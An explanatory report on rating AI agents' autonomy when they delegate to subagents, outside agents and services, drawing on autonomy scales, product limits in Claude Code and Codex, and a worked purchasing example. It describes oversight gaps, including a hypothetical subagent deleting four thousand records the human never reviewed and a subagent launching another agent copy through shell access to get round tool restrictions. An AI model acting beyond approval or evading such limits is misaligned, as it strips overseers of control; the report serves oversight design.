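# Rating autonomy when AI agents delegate to subagents, outside agents and services

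## Autonomy scales and delegation chains

An autonomy scale ranks automated systems by how much they do without a person. A typical scale runs from machines that help on request while a person does the work to machines that work alone while a person can at most watch. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, first for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and later for cars. Organisations now apply them to AI agents, partly to decide how closely to supervise them. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) classifies the risk of agents that a company builds for itself. It uses five autonomy levels and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

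These scales fit a person working with one system. But many AI agents can pass part of a task to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third, or to a service that another company runs. A delegation chain consists of the people, agents and services a task passes through, from the human who set it to whatever finally acts. Someone rating a chain's autonomy will find no obvious place on the scales for anything after the first agent.

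### Agents, tool calls and subagents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Chess engines and self-driving cars would count, but this report covers agents that run on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. By itself, such a model only produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software around the model, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a harness and a scaffold. This software runs the model in a loop, and the loop distinguishes an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow.

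On each turn of the loop, the model typically receives the task and a record of everything so far. It then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as search the web or delete a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the model takes another turn. The tools are whatever the software will operate on the model's behalf, and they can include a browser, a mail account or a company's payment system.

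A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and that the same organisation runs. If a different organisation runs it, it is an outside agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starting a subagent is a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can take in at once). It ordinarily receives none of the conversation between the user and the main agent. It works from a message the main agent writes and sends back a summary when it finishes.

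That separation is much of the reason to delegate. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that when one agent does everything in one conversation, test logs and search results pile up and bury the user's requirements, and the model's performance degrades. A subagent keeps that material in its own context window. Several subagents can also work at the same time, for instance on separate parts of a document too long for any one of them. A developer can give a subagent specialised instructions, restrict its tools, or run it on a cheaper model. Outside agents and services supply what the first agent lacks altogether, such as access to another firm's inventory, which even a very capable agent can't look up unless a system at that firm responds.

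Delegation also raises the total bill, because every subagent does its own model and tool work. OpenAI advises care when several agents write to the same code at once, because their edits can conflict, and recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading.

In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that coding agents now widely supported subagents, and he listed the documentation for several of them (Willison 2026). More recently, the decision to use a subagent has begun to shift from the user to the agent. In May 2026 OpenAI still told users that Codex, its programming agent, would start subagents only if they explicitly asked. By September OpenAI was describing a setting called Ultra, at which ChatGPT may delegate unasked if parallel work would help. At other settings it still needs a request, though Codex will also follow a delegation rule in a project's instruction files.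 Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that once a developer has defined a custom subagent, Claude hands over any task that matches its description without anyone prompting it. Subagents in Claude Code can also start their own subagents, down to five levels below the main conversation. A person can therefore start a delegation chain without asking for one or knowing how long it is.

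### One operator, one computer

The best-known early scale came out of work on teleoperators, machines with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels for dividing work between a human operator and a computer. At level 1 the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 10 the computer does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides the human should know.

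Every level of the scale involves one decision that passes between the same two parties, "the human" and "the computer". This suited the machinery of the period. An operator could store a routine for unscrewing a nut, have the computer run it through a mechanical arm, and press a stop button if something looked wrong. The arm could not delegate the work, so it did more or less what the operator had approved.

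*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can rate high on one scale and low on another. For example, a machine might collect and sort data by itself but leave the choice of action to its operator. The four scales are an improvement in detail, but they still describe one system with one operator. The levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering society, similarly describe one vehicle with one driver.

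### Five levels by the role of the user

Writers on AI agents have borrowed freely from this tradition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, finds that some scales rate autonomy by how the agent performs on tasks, some by the agent's role, and some by the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues take the last approach. They define autonomy as "the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without ..." and name each of their five levels after what the user does.

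| Level | User's role | How the work divides | What the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Planning stays with the user, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do the work; the user can take over any part at any time | A way to pass control back and forth, and a shared view of progress |
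| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | A way for the user to give full feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, in a high-risk state or in need of approval | Requests for approval before consequential actions, with conditions that the user can adjust |
| L5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off-switch, and no other way for the user to take part |

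Feng and colleagues use the same agent at every level, with the same model, tools and computer, to show that the levels describe a design and not a kind of machine. The user always asks for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly, and the user does the data analysis. When this agent runs into a paywall, it reports the problem and the user decides what to do. At L3 the user can no longer take over or rewrite the agent's work but can ask for changes, and the agent revises its plan in response. At L4 the agent shows its plan for information only. It asks the user for a login or an access key, and checks with the user once more before writing up, to confirm the format it has picked. At L5 the agent delivers a report.

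Agents at L3 and L4 both stop and ask the user, so the levels can look similar, but they ask for different things. An L3 agent might ask what the user needs from the report, whereas an L4 agent has already settled that and asks for confirmation. The user loses more control between L4 and L5, because at L5 the user has no approval to give and can only use a switch that shuts everything down.

Whether any system operates at L5 depends on how L5 is defined. *Defining AI Agents* holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues, writing in 2025, listed two research systems as examples of L5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out machine-learning experiments and writes them up. These examples fit their definition, under which a system reaches L5 by giving the user no way to get involved, even if it isn't especially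 good at anything.

This is why it helps to keep three words apart:

- Autonomy is how far an agent acts without involving its user.
- Capability is how well it can do the work.
- Permission is what it may touch, including tools, data and money.

Each can change while the others stay put. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy. An agent that can reach nothing but a calculator, yet runs all day in the background with no one supervising it, has high autonomy and hardly any permission. (Feng and colleagues make this last point under the name of "agency", a broader idea that covers the capacity to form an intention and act on it.)

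Mixing them up leads to bad judgements of risk. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent passes, and an L4 agent fails because it stops for approval. But if the L4 agent needed only one click from a user to continue, the two agents carry similar risks. Conversely, if a company removes an agent's access to the payment system, the agent can do less damage but consults people as often as before.

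### When agent A calls agent B

Suppose a person asks agent A to clean up a company's customer records. A draws up a plan (find the duplicates, merge them, remove what is left over) and waits for approval. The person reads the plan and approves it. A then starts agent B and tells it to remove the leftovers, and B deletes four thousand records.

A belongs at L4 because its design makes it stop for sign-off before consequential work. "The human approves" accurately describes A but not necessarily B. B may have stopped to show the person a list of records before deleting anything, asked A and received a yes (an agent's "user" in a chain can be another machine), or asked nobody. In all three cases, the person saw the same thing before approving the plan, and A's rating is the same. But anyone had a chance to notice that B had counted every customer without a phone number as a leftover only if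 B came back to the person.

The person approved a plan that mentioned the deletion, but that approval covers only as much of B's work as the plan spelled out. A careful plan might spell out a good deal, but this one mentioned the deletion only in a phrase. A wrote its instruction to B after the approval, and B chose the records after that, so the two agents decided what the phrase covered.

The way subagents receive their work widens the gap. In Claude Code, B would ordinarily see only the message from A, not the approved conversation. If the person had told A to leave recent customers alone, that condition would reach B if A passed it on or if it was also in the project's instruction file, which most subagents load. Likewise, if B had started another agent, C, to do the deleting, C's output would go to B, and only B's summary would return to the main conversation. Anthropic provides a panel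 where the person can see the whole tree of subagents, but B does not have to wait for them to look, and whether B's permission requests reach them depends on the settings.

Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 has the same difficulty. It describes one computer that selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. Here A selected something and the human approved it, but B then made a further selection and carried that out. L4 also has a problem of its own, because it relies on the agent to recognise a consequential action. Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard even for a single agent. It is presumably harder for A, whose only act at the crucial moment was to send a message to another agent.

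So an L4 label based on A alone may be accurate about A but mislead anyone who takes it as a description of the whole arrangement. Each agent in the chain may have a different level, so a rater needs a rule for combining them into a single level for the chain. The rater also has to find out whether and where a human approves anything between the person's request and the deletion of the records.

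## Drawing the chain before rating it

A rater needs to know what a chain contains before finding the human approvals in it or combining several agents' levels into one. The practical way to find out is to draw the chain as a graph, with a point for every party that receives part of the task and an arrow from each caller to whatever it calls. Each arrow is a link, meaning one act of delegation. The graph usually branches, because one agent may call several others, and two branches can meet again at a service they both use.

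### A purchasing example

Suppose a manager asks an agent, P, to restock three laboratories for up to €20,000. P is the root agent, the one that takes the task directly from a human. It draws up a plan, which the manager reviews and edits. P then starts four subagents. Three of them (S1, S2 and S3) each count the stock in one laboratory and can only read records. The fourth, N, buys the supplies and must ask its caller before placing any order over €500.

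N deals with a supplier's agent, X. X calls a freight broker's agent, Y, to arrange delivery. N pays through Z, a fixed payment service.

```
manager
└── P             root agent
    ├── S1        stock counter
    ├── S2        stock counter
    ├── S3        stock counter
    └── N         buyer
        ├── X     supplier's agent
        │   └── Y     freight broker's agent
        └── Z     payment service
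```

In one run, N places 38 orders averaging €450, for a total of €17,100, which is within the manager's budget. No order is over €500, so N doesn't have to ask its caller about any of them.

### Parties and links

A party is anyone or anything that receives part of the task and either acts on it or passes it on. *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents* (Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues, 2026) sorts participants into language-model agents, humans and other services, and lists separately any written process that fixes the order of the steps. It also distinguishes asking a person to do a task from having a person monitor the work or provide input. If P asks a technician to count a shelf by hand, the technician is a party and needs an arrow. A colleague who only watches a dashboard doesn't need an arrow, because they have received no task.

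How to draw tools is less obvious. When an agent deletes a file, its own software does the work, and drawing the file system as a party would only add clutter. The rater can note such tools as things the agent can affect. A tool deserves its own point if another organisation runs it, if it controls money, or if nobody is sure what happens behind it. Z gets its own point because it moves money.

An arrow means that a task has been handed over, whether or not a new agent was started to do it. In the multi-agent mode of OpenAI's API, for example, one action creates a subagent and another gives more work to an existing one. Both are delegation, so both belong on the drawing. One arrow with a number beside it is enough for repeated calls on the same terms, such as N's 38 orders, but the rater should draw another arrow if the terms change.

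### What to record on each link

| Link | Task handed over | Authority | Effects within reach | May delegate further? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager → P | Restock three laboratories | Spend up to €20,000 | Everything its subagents can do | Yes | Manager |
| P → S1, S2, S3 | Count the stock in one laboratory | Read stock records | None | No | P or the manager |
| P → N | Buy what is missing | Place orders up to €500; ask P above that | Orders, payments, messages to suppliers | Yes | P or the manager |
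| N → X | Supply the goods | Fill the orders N places | Shipments, invoices | Yes (it calls Y) | The supplier; N can only cancel orders |
| X → Y | Arrange delivery | Unknown to the manager | Freight bookings | Unknown | The freight broker |
| N → Z | Pay for an order | Pay the amount N states | Money leaving the account | No | Whoever controls the account |

Authority is what the caller has permitted, while the effects within reach are what the other party could bring about. The two can differ widely. N has authority for orders up to €500, but if Z will pay any amount, N could spend €5,000 in a single order. The effects column should cover the whole task as well as each action. N's rule doesn't limit the number of orders, so forty orders of €500 would use up the manager's €20,000 without N asking anyone.

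An agent's list of tools is the best evidence of what it can affect. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues built agents to control the lighting in a simulated room. They observed that people often assume such agents have a lot of autonomy, although the connected tools clearly restrict what the agents can find out and do. If an agent can only read sensors, keep a log and adjust a lamp, the worst result of a bad choice is a room that is too bright or too dark.

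Some tools are so general that a rater can learn little from their names. Anthropic describes a subagent for reading a database whose only tool runs commands on the computer. To keep the subagent read-only, a script checks each command before it runs and blocks any that contain words such as INSERT or DELETE. A rater who writes "read-only" beside S1 should also write down what makes it read-only.

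The last column may need two names. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes withdrawing an agent's authority to act for someone from shutting the agent down. If a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer may be able to withdraw the agent's authority, but only the vendor can shut it down. The paper also distinguishes the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. P assigns N its task, but N acts for the manager. X takes orders from N and presumably acts for the supplier. The arrows show only who called each agent, so it helps to note beside each one whom it acts for.

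### Agent or fixed service?

Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, so a rater can't tell from a product's name what to draw. For the drawing, a party that chooses its own steps is an agent, and one that follows fixed steps is a service. The drawing can stop at either one if it can't call others.

| | Cannot call others | Can call others |
|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed steps | A service, and the end of the branch. Example: Z | A service with more of the chain behind it. Example: order-processing software that calls an agent to choose a courier |
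| Chooses its own steps | An agent, and the end of the branch. Example: S1 | An agent with more of the chain behind it. Example: N |

The order-processing software is the easiest of these to get wrong. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues describe such arrangements, where ordinary process software runs a fixed sequence and calls an agent at certain points. The software makes no choices, so a rater might reasonably end the branch there and miss the agent it calls.

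Knowing the task isn't enough to apply the test. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues had language models control the lighting in several versions of their system. Another version used no model and applied nine fixed rules, such as setting a low light if a sensor detected movement at night. They note that a service could replace an agent in a simple case like this, especially if the rules for switching the light are fixed. A rater therefore has to look at how the party works, or ask whoever runs it.

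A service that contains a model isn't necessarily an agent. A payment service might use a model to read the amount off an invoice and then always do the same thing with the result. It could misread the amount, but it would still be following fixed steps. If the payment company let the model decide when to pay and from which account, Z would become an agent, even though N's calls to it might look the same as before.

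### Chains that take shape during the run

The purchasing chain is easy to draw because the example describes every party. In a real system, P might decide during the run how many subagents to start and what to tell them. Rinderle-Ma and colleagues score each arrangement by how much of its process is explicit. The score is zero when the logic is hidden inside the model, which leaves a rater with no written process to read beforehand. OpenAI advises developers to prefer a single agent if they need a "fixed, deterministic execution graph", meaning the same steps in the same arrangement every time.

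The size of a chain can also depend on the data. In June 2026 OpenAI described an experimental feature in Codex that read a spreadsheet and started one subagent for each row. The same instruction would start three subagents if the spreadsheet listed three laboratories and three hundred if it listed three hundred.

When the parties aren't known in advance, the rater can draw the limits on the chain:

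- who may start agents
- the maximum depth *d*, which is the number of levels of subagents allowed below the root agent
- the maximum branching *b*, which is the most subagents that any one agent may start during the task

The root agent can start *b* subagents, each of those can start *b* more, and so on down to level *d*. The largest possible number of subagents is therefore

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

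With *b* = 5 and *d* = 3, this is 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents, not counting the root.

Few runs would come near 155, but the formula shows how much each limit matters. Allowing a fourth level raises the maximum to 780, while removing the third lowers it to 30. Restricting which agents may start others can lower it even further. If only one of each agent's five subagents may do so, each level adds five agents, and three levels give 15. The purchasing chain is restricted in this way, since N can delegate but the stock counters cannot.

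The count covers only subagents. X may have its own tree at the supplier's end, and the manager's settings for P won't limit that tree.

### Limits in Claude Code and Codex

Products come with limits that a rater can use, though they change often and don't always include the ones the formula needs.

| Product | Documentation as of | Depth | Running at once | Total number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 by default, adjustable | 20 by default, adjustable | No limit |
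| Codex | June 2026 | 1 by default, adjustable | 6 by default, adjustable | No limit stated |
| Codex | September 2026 | No setting listed | Adjustable; Codex chooses the default | No limit stated |
| OpenAI API, multi-agent mode (beta) | November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 by default, adjustable | No fixed limit |

In July 2026 Claude Code still allowed five levels, and according to Anthropic users could not change that. By November the default had fallen to three and users could raise or lower it. A rater should therefore record the version and the actual setting.

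The change in Codex is harder to interpret. In June OpenAI recommended leaving the depth setting at 1, which lets the main agent start subagents but stops those subagents from starting more. It warned that a higher value could turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", with higher costs and less predictable behaviour. In September OpenAI no longer listed a depth setting, but it did list a switch that turns off the multi-agent tools. A rater who can't confirm the depth limit in the installed version should treat it as unknown.

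Limiting how many agents run at once does not limit branching. With Claude Code's default limit of 20, all 155 agents in the earlier calculation could run during one session, as long as some started after others had finished. According to Anthropic, resuming a finished subagent counts toward the limit, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it. The limit also doesn't apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. Agents in some other features, such as agent teams, have separate limits.

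Claude Code therefore sets a value for *d* but not for *b*. A developer could set *b* to five with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block it. The script would count the subagents each agent had started and block any beyond the fifth. Telling P to start no more than five is weaker, because P might not comply.

Controlling which agents may start others is simpler. If a developer leaves the Agent tool off a subagent's list of tools, the subagent can't use it to start other agents. But a subagent that can run commands on the computer might still be able to launch another copy of Claude Code that way. Developers also have less control over which agents a subagent may start. When a custom agent runs the main conversation, its developer can list the types of subagent it may use. Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition, so giving N the Agent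 tool for one purpose may also give it access to other types of subagent.

### What a drawing can miss

N's developer may have drawn X as an ordinary ordering system, because an agent and a fixed service could accept orders and send confirmations in the same way from N's side. If the supplier replaces its software with an agent, the drawing goes out of date even though no one at the manager's organisation has made a mistake. Until the supplier confirms how X works, the rater should mark X as a possible agent that may call others. The link from X to Y is even easier to miss, because N takes no part in it.

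Subagents started by other subagents are also hard to see, because their results usually go only to the agent that started them. If N started twelve subagents to compare prices, P would receive one report from N, and the manager's drawing would still show N working alone. Claude Code's panel helps only during the work, because a subagent's row disappears as soon as the subagent finishes successfully.

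To reconstruct the tree after a run, a rater needs records kept by the surrounding software. Anthropic stated in July 2026 that Claude Code saved a transcript for each subagent and deleted it after 30 days by default. In the multi-agent mode of OpenAI's API, each agent's name shows its place in the tree, so "/root/reviewer/tester" is a tester below a reviewer, which is below the root agent. Asking the agents what they did is a poor substitute for such records, and Rinderle-Ma and colleagues advise against relying on agents for logging even when the agents have a logging tool.

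Agents can also affect one another without handing over a task. If N and S1 use the same login for the stock system, S1 can do whatever that login allows, and the system's records may not show which of them made a change. Shared tools can cause a similar problem. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, every agent in the tree has access to the tools in the developer's request. If the developer includes Z so that N can pay, the stock counters can ask for payments as well, unless the developer's own software checks which agent is asking. Dashed lines work well for marking shared logins, files and tools, but they can't cover everything, since agents sometimes open channels that nobody planned.

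In Claude Code, a shared file can connect runs weeks apart. Anthropic lets developers give a subagent a memory folder that lasts from one session to the next. At the start of each session, the subagent's instructions include the beginning of a file from that folder. If S1 once recorded that a cupboard was always empty, S1 might skip it in a later session, and N would order supplies the laboratory already had. Turning on the memory also gives the subagent tools for writing and editing files, so a stock counter with a memory is no longer strictly read-only.

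## Rating each link: who plays the user

A rater applying Feng and colleagues' five levels to an arrow on the drawing has to know who the user is. The manager is the user on the arrow from the manager to P, but the arrow from P to N has no person at either end.

Feng and colleagues define a user as "an entity, human or AI, who issues an initial request for the agent's services". In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks the chatbot a question, the roles stay the same because the chatbot made the original request. On a drawing, the user on any link is the caller, so N's user is P, not the manager.

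### A machine as the approver

This definition lets a rater apply one scale to every link. N must ask P before placing an order over €500, so N is an L4 agent whose approver is another agent. If only people could be users, the rater would have to leave N unrated or pretend that the manager supervised it directly.

Link ratings also help developers choose agents that fit together. An L4 agent needs a caller that can grant or refuse approval, an L3 agent needs one with preferences or expertise to offer, and an L2 agent needs one that can take over the work. If P had no way to answer N's requests, N would stop at the first order over €500 and wait. Feng and colleagues point out that a system of only L1 agents would stall, since every agent would be waiting to be assigned a task. A system of L5 agents would keep going, but its agents might communicate so little that developers would struggle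 to steer, debug or audit it. Feng and colleagues expect a mix of levels, or many L2 agents working together, to be more useful. They also propose certificates that state an agent's maximum level, partly because developers can't always inspect one another's agents.

A level rated this way no longer describes human control. Under the definition, every agent below the root could be L4 and stop for approval before each consequential action without any person seeing a request, though most people who read "L4, user as approver" will picture a person looking at it. Two chains could also have identical levels on every link even though a manager approved all the large orders in one and none in the other. An organisation that uses levels to decide how closely to supervise its agents needs to know which of those chains it has.

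### Two levels for each agent

A rater can keep both kinds of information by recording two levels:

- The level toward the caller is how far the agent acts without involving whoever called it.
- The level toward the human is how far the agent acts without involving any accountable person in the chain.

For a root agent the two levels are the same, because its caller is a person. For any other agent, the rater finds each point where the agent stops to ask and traces the request up the drawing. The request counts toward the human level only if it must reach a person before the work continues. A request that another agent may answer doesn't count, even if that agent usually passes it on.

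The rating also depends on what the person can do with the request. Suppose N asked P which brands to buy, and P turned each question into a yes-or-no choice for the manager. N would be L3 toward P, which could give a full answer, but L4 toward the manager, who could only approve or refuse.

Some requests never reach the human, so an agent's level toward the human is usually the same as its level toward the caller or higher. It can be lower if the agent can contact a person directly. If N's software showed each large order on the manager's screen and waited for an answer without involving P, N would be L5 toward P and L4 toward the manager.

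An agent's level toward the human also depends on parts of the chain that its developer may never see. A developer could move N, unchanged, from P to another root agent that answers purchasing requests by itself. N would still be L4 toward its caller but would now be L5 toward the human. The rater therefore has to rate N again whenever its caller changes or what its caller may approve changes.

### Levels for the purchasing chain

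| Agent | Caller | Level toward the caller | Level toward the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Manager | L3 | L3 |
| S1, S2, S3 | P | L5 | L5 |
| N | P | L4 | L4 if P must forward N's requests to the manager; L5 if P may answer them |
| X | N | L5 | L5 toward the manager; unknown toward the supplier's staff |
| Y | X | L5 | L5 toward the manager; unknown toward the freight broker's staff |

P fits L3 better than L2, though this is a judgement call. P plans and runs the whole job while the manager contributes changes to the plan. Feng and colleagues associate direct editing of a plan with L2, and the manager did edit P's plan. But at L2 the manager could also take over any part of the work at any time, and P offers no way to do that.

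The stock counters are L5 because they count and report without ever asking anything. P or the manager can stop them, which L5 allows. The rating may look alarming for agents that can only read records, so it belongs next to the effects column of the link table.

N's rating toward the human depends on whether P's settings allow it to answer. If they do, a €5,000 order could go through after two agents exchange messages, without any person seeing it. P could instead be allowed to approve orders up to €2,000 and required to forward anything larger. N would then be L5 toward the manager up to €2,000 and L4 above it, and the rater should record the threshold and both levels.

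N never had to ask for approval in the run described earlier, but it still counts as L4 toward P, because the levels describe an agent's design. Someone who only watched that run would have thought N was an L5 agent.

X takes an order and fills it without consulting N. N can cancel, which gives it about as much control as an off-switch. Y treats X the same way. The supplier or the broker may have employees who approve large shipments, but the manager can't see them, which is why the table has "unknown". Z has no row because it follows fixed steps and has no autonomy to rate. N decides when Z pays and how much, so the payments are rated under N's levels.

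### Published levels for whole products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documentation, demos and a few developers' comments. They did not test how the agents behaved.

Most products received a range. ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a terminal for its user, was rated L2 to L4. Perplexity's browser, Comet, was rated L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, was rated L1 to L3 while the customer designs an agent and L5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers.

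Claude Code, which can start subagents, is rated L1 to L4 to cover its different modes. In plan mode it behaves much like a chatbot, and with automatic approval on it can take many steps without asking. Its entry does not cover subagents. A rater can narrow the range to the mode in use as a starting point for the root agent's level relative to the human user, but still has to rate everything below the root.

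For platforms on which customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. This is a sensible way to avoid understating the product, but a given customer may have built something much more limited. Six of the 30 products, all sold to businesses, also support Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents made by different companies work together. A product's range can't cover an outside agent that a customer connects to it later.

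A rater will usually have to gather evidence about individual agents. Researchers have proposed reading the code, giving the agent more and more help until it succeeds at a task, and scoring delegation on a continuous scale.

### Reading the orchestration code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates applications without running them, by reading their orchestration code, the software that runs the agents and carries messages between them. This is cheap and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during a test. The paper scores applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems with one or more agents, on five attributes, two concerning impact (actions and environment) and three concerning oversight.

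| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container that shields the host computer | Can reach the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Developers fix the agents' interactions in advance | Interactions vary but must end | No limit on interactions |
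| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The rater finds the setting that controls each attribute and reads its value. In AutoGen, for instance, every agent has a human_input_mode setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting determines whether code runs inside a container, and others limit the number of exchanges between agents. The rater has to check the application itself, because developers can change the framework's defaults. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default of running code inside a container.

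Three researchers scored ten applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), and least on actions (0.30). Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or bring in a second framework, so it is hard to find everything an application can do.

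Of the three approaches, researchers have tried only this one on existing multi-agent applications, and they found the problem that two levels are meant to expose. Two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, had one subagent that involved a person, while the subagents that carried out the work ran without one. Cihon and colleagues warn that nested conversations can produce the same arrangement. A top-level agent talks to the user while it runs many subagents that never do, so a rater who only checks for a human in the loop will find one and may stop there.

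A single rating for such an application can be unstable. In the final scores for human involvement, GraphRAG was at the lowest level of autonomy and Dream Team at the highest, even though the scoring guide put mixed settings in the middle. The difference may come from the person's role, which Cihon and colleagues note could be the main source of input or only a fallback. Either way, a rater can avoid the problem by scoring each agent separately, which is easy in AutoGen because each agent has its own setting.

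Only the oversight attributes are relevant to the autonomy level as Feng and colleagues define it. Actions and environment describe what an agent can affect, so they belong in the effects column of the link table. For example, GPT-Academic always consulted its user but could run any code on an unrestricted computer, and averaging the five scores would have hidden both facts.

A setting's name can also mislead. An AutoGen agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, but if a developer has given it an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay. A rater who reads the code for N should therefore check the line that compares each order with €500, and also where N's request goes, whether P's model may write the answer, and what happens if no answer comes.

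Even careful code inspection leaves some questions open. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. Their method can't settle this because it records whether an agent consults a person, but not what about. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. Code inspection is also of little use for X and Y unless the supplier and the broker share their code.

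### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues propose to observe the interaction directly, in what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent works on a set of test tasks with a standby user available, who may be a person or another agent. The evaluator sets a threshold for success and then proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent works without any help. If it reaches the threshold, it is L5.
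2. If it fails, the standby user gives the kind of help typical of L4, such as approving or rejecting requests. The user keeps a log.
3. If the agent fails again, the user moves on to help typical of L3, such as feedback and preferences, and so on down the scale.
4. When the agent reaches the threshold, the evaluator reads the log and assigns the level that matches the help it received.

An agent may need five rounds before it reaches L1, which is expensive. To save rounds, the evaluator can start at the level the agent probably has, then give less help if the agent succeeds and more if it fails.

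Feng and colleagues only sketch this procedure and report no trial of it, on one agent or on several. The rating it gives could depend on the choice of tasks and pass threshold. Suppose N's test has ten purchasing tasks, three of which call for an order over €500. Without help, N completes seven and waits for approval on the other three. If the threshold is eight, N fails the first round, passes once the standby user approves its requests, and is rated L4. If the threshold is seven, N passes the first round and is rated L5, as it would be on a test with no large orders. The evaluator therefore needs tasks that trigger every rule requiring the agent to ask, and a threshold high enough that the agent can't pass without completing them.

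A deeper problem is that the test can give an incompetent agent too low an autonomy level. If a developer removes N's €500 rule and gives it no other reason to consult anyone, N is L5 by design. But if N keeps ordering the wrong supplies, it fails the first round, and the evaluator looks for a lower level at which it might succeed. N might end up with a lower level, or with none, although it would never ask for help in real use. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which matches how much help it seeks only if the agent is competent and stops solely because its design requires it to.

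The choice of standby user determines which of an agent's two levels the test can measure. If P or a stand-in for P answers N's requests, the test measures N's level toward its caller. To measure N's level toward the human, an evaluator could run the whole chain, allow only the manager to give help, and log which agent each request came from. If N's large orders went through with no request about them in the log, P must have answered. This would take more work than testing N alone, but it would also reveal requests that P should have forwarded and didn't.

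### Scoring delegation from 0 to 1

Five levels can't show small differences. N would stay at L4 if its limit rose from €500 to €5,000, although it would ask far less often. A continuous score could in principle show the change.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) describes a system that sets such a number while the agents are working. Each time an agent hands over a task, the system picks a subagent and a degree of delegation, α. The subagent only makes a recommendation at α = 0 and acts without review at α = 1. In between, the system blends the subagent's proposed action with a baseline action that a person might have specified. If N wanted to order 100 boxes of gloves and the baseline was 60, α = 0.5 would give an order of 80.

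The system chooses α by weighing safety against efficiency. It tries to minimise

λ × (safety loss) + (1 − λ) × (efficiency loss)

where the safety loss is the expected share of unsafe decisions, the efficiency loss is the expected cost of unfinished or poor work, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The system learns to raise λ when the situation looks risky, which pushes α down. It must also keep the probability of a safe decision above a fixed minimum. Experts decide beforehand what counts as unsafe. In Sun's medical example, one rule forbids an α above 0.70 for patients whose severity score is over 20.

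α is ambiguous at low values. Sun writes that "the principal agent (or a human supervisor) retains control" there, so the same number could mean that the manager decides or that P does. A rater would need separate α values relative to the caller and the human. Blending also makes sense for quantities, such as N's order of 80 boxes, but not for every action, such as deleting a file. α records how much authority the system meant to hand over, and Sun acknowledges that the method doesn't cover a subagent that carries out a safely delegated task unsafely.

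Sun also uses α to divide responsibility along a chain. An agent's share is the product of the α values down to it, multiplied by the fraction it did not pass on. If P delegates to N at 0.8 and N delegates to X at 0.5, N's share is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. X passes nothing on, so its share is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The shares add up to the first α, which is 0.8 here, and not always to 1 as Sun claims. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.2, which is presumably P's. A rater might also object that if N delegates fully, its share falls to zero, as if it bore no responsibility for choosing X.

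The first version of the paper contains no experimental results, only a plan to test the system on hospital records, share prices and data from a tutoring program. No finding on a multi-agent system supports it yet.

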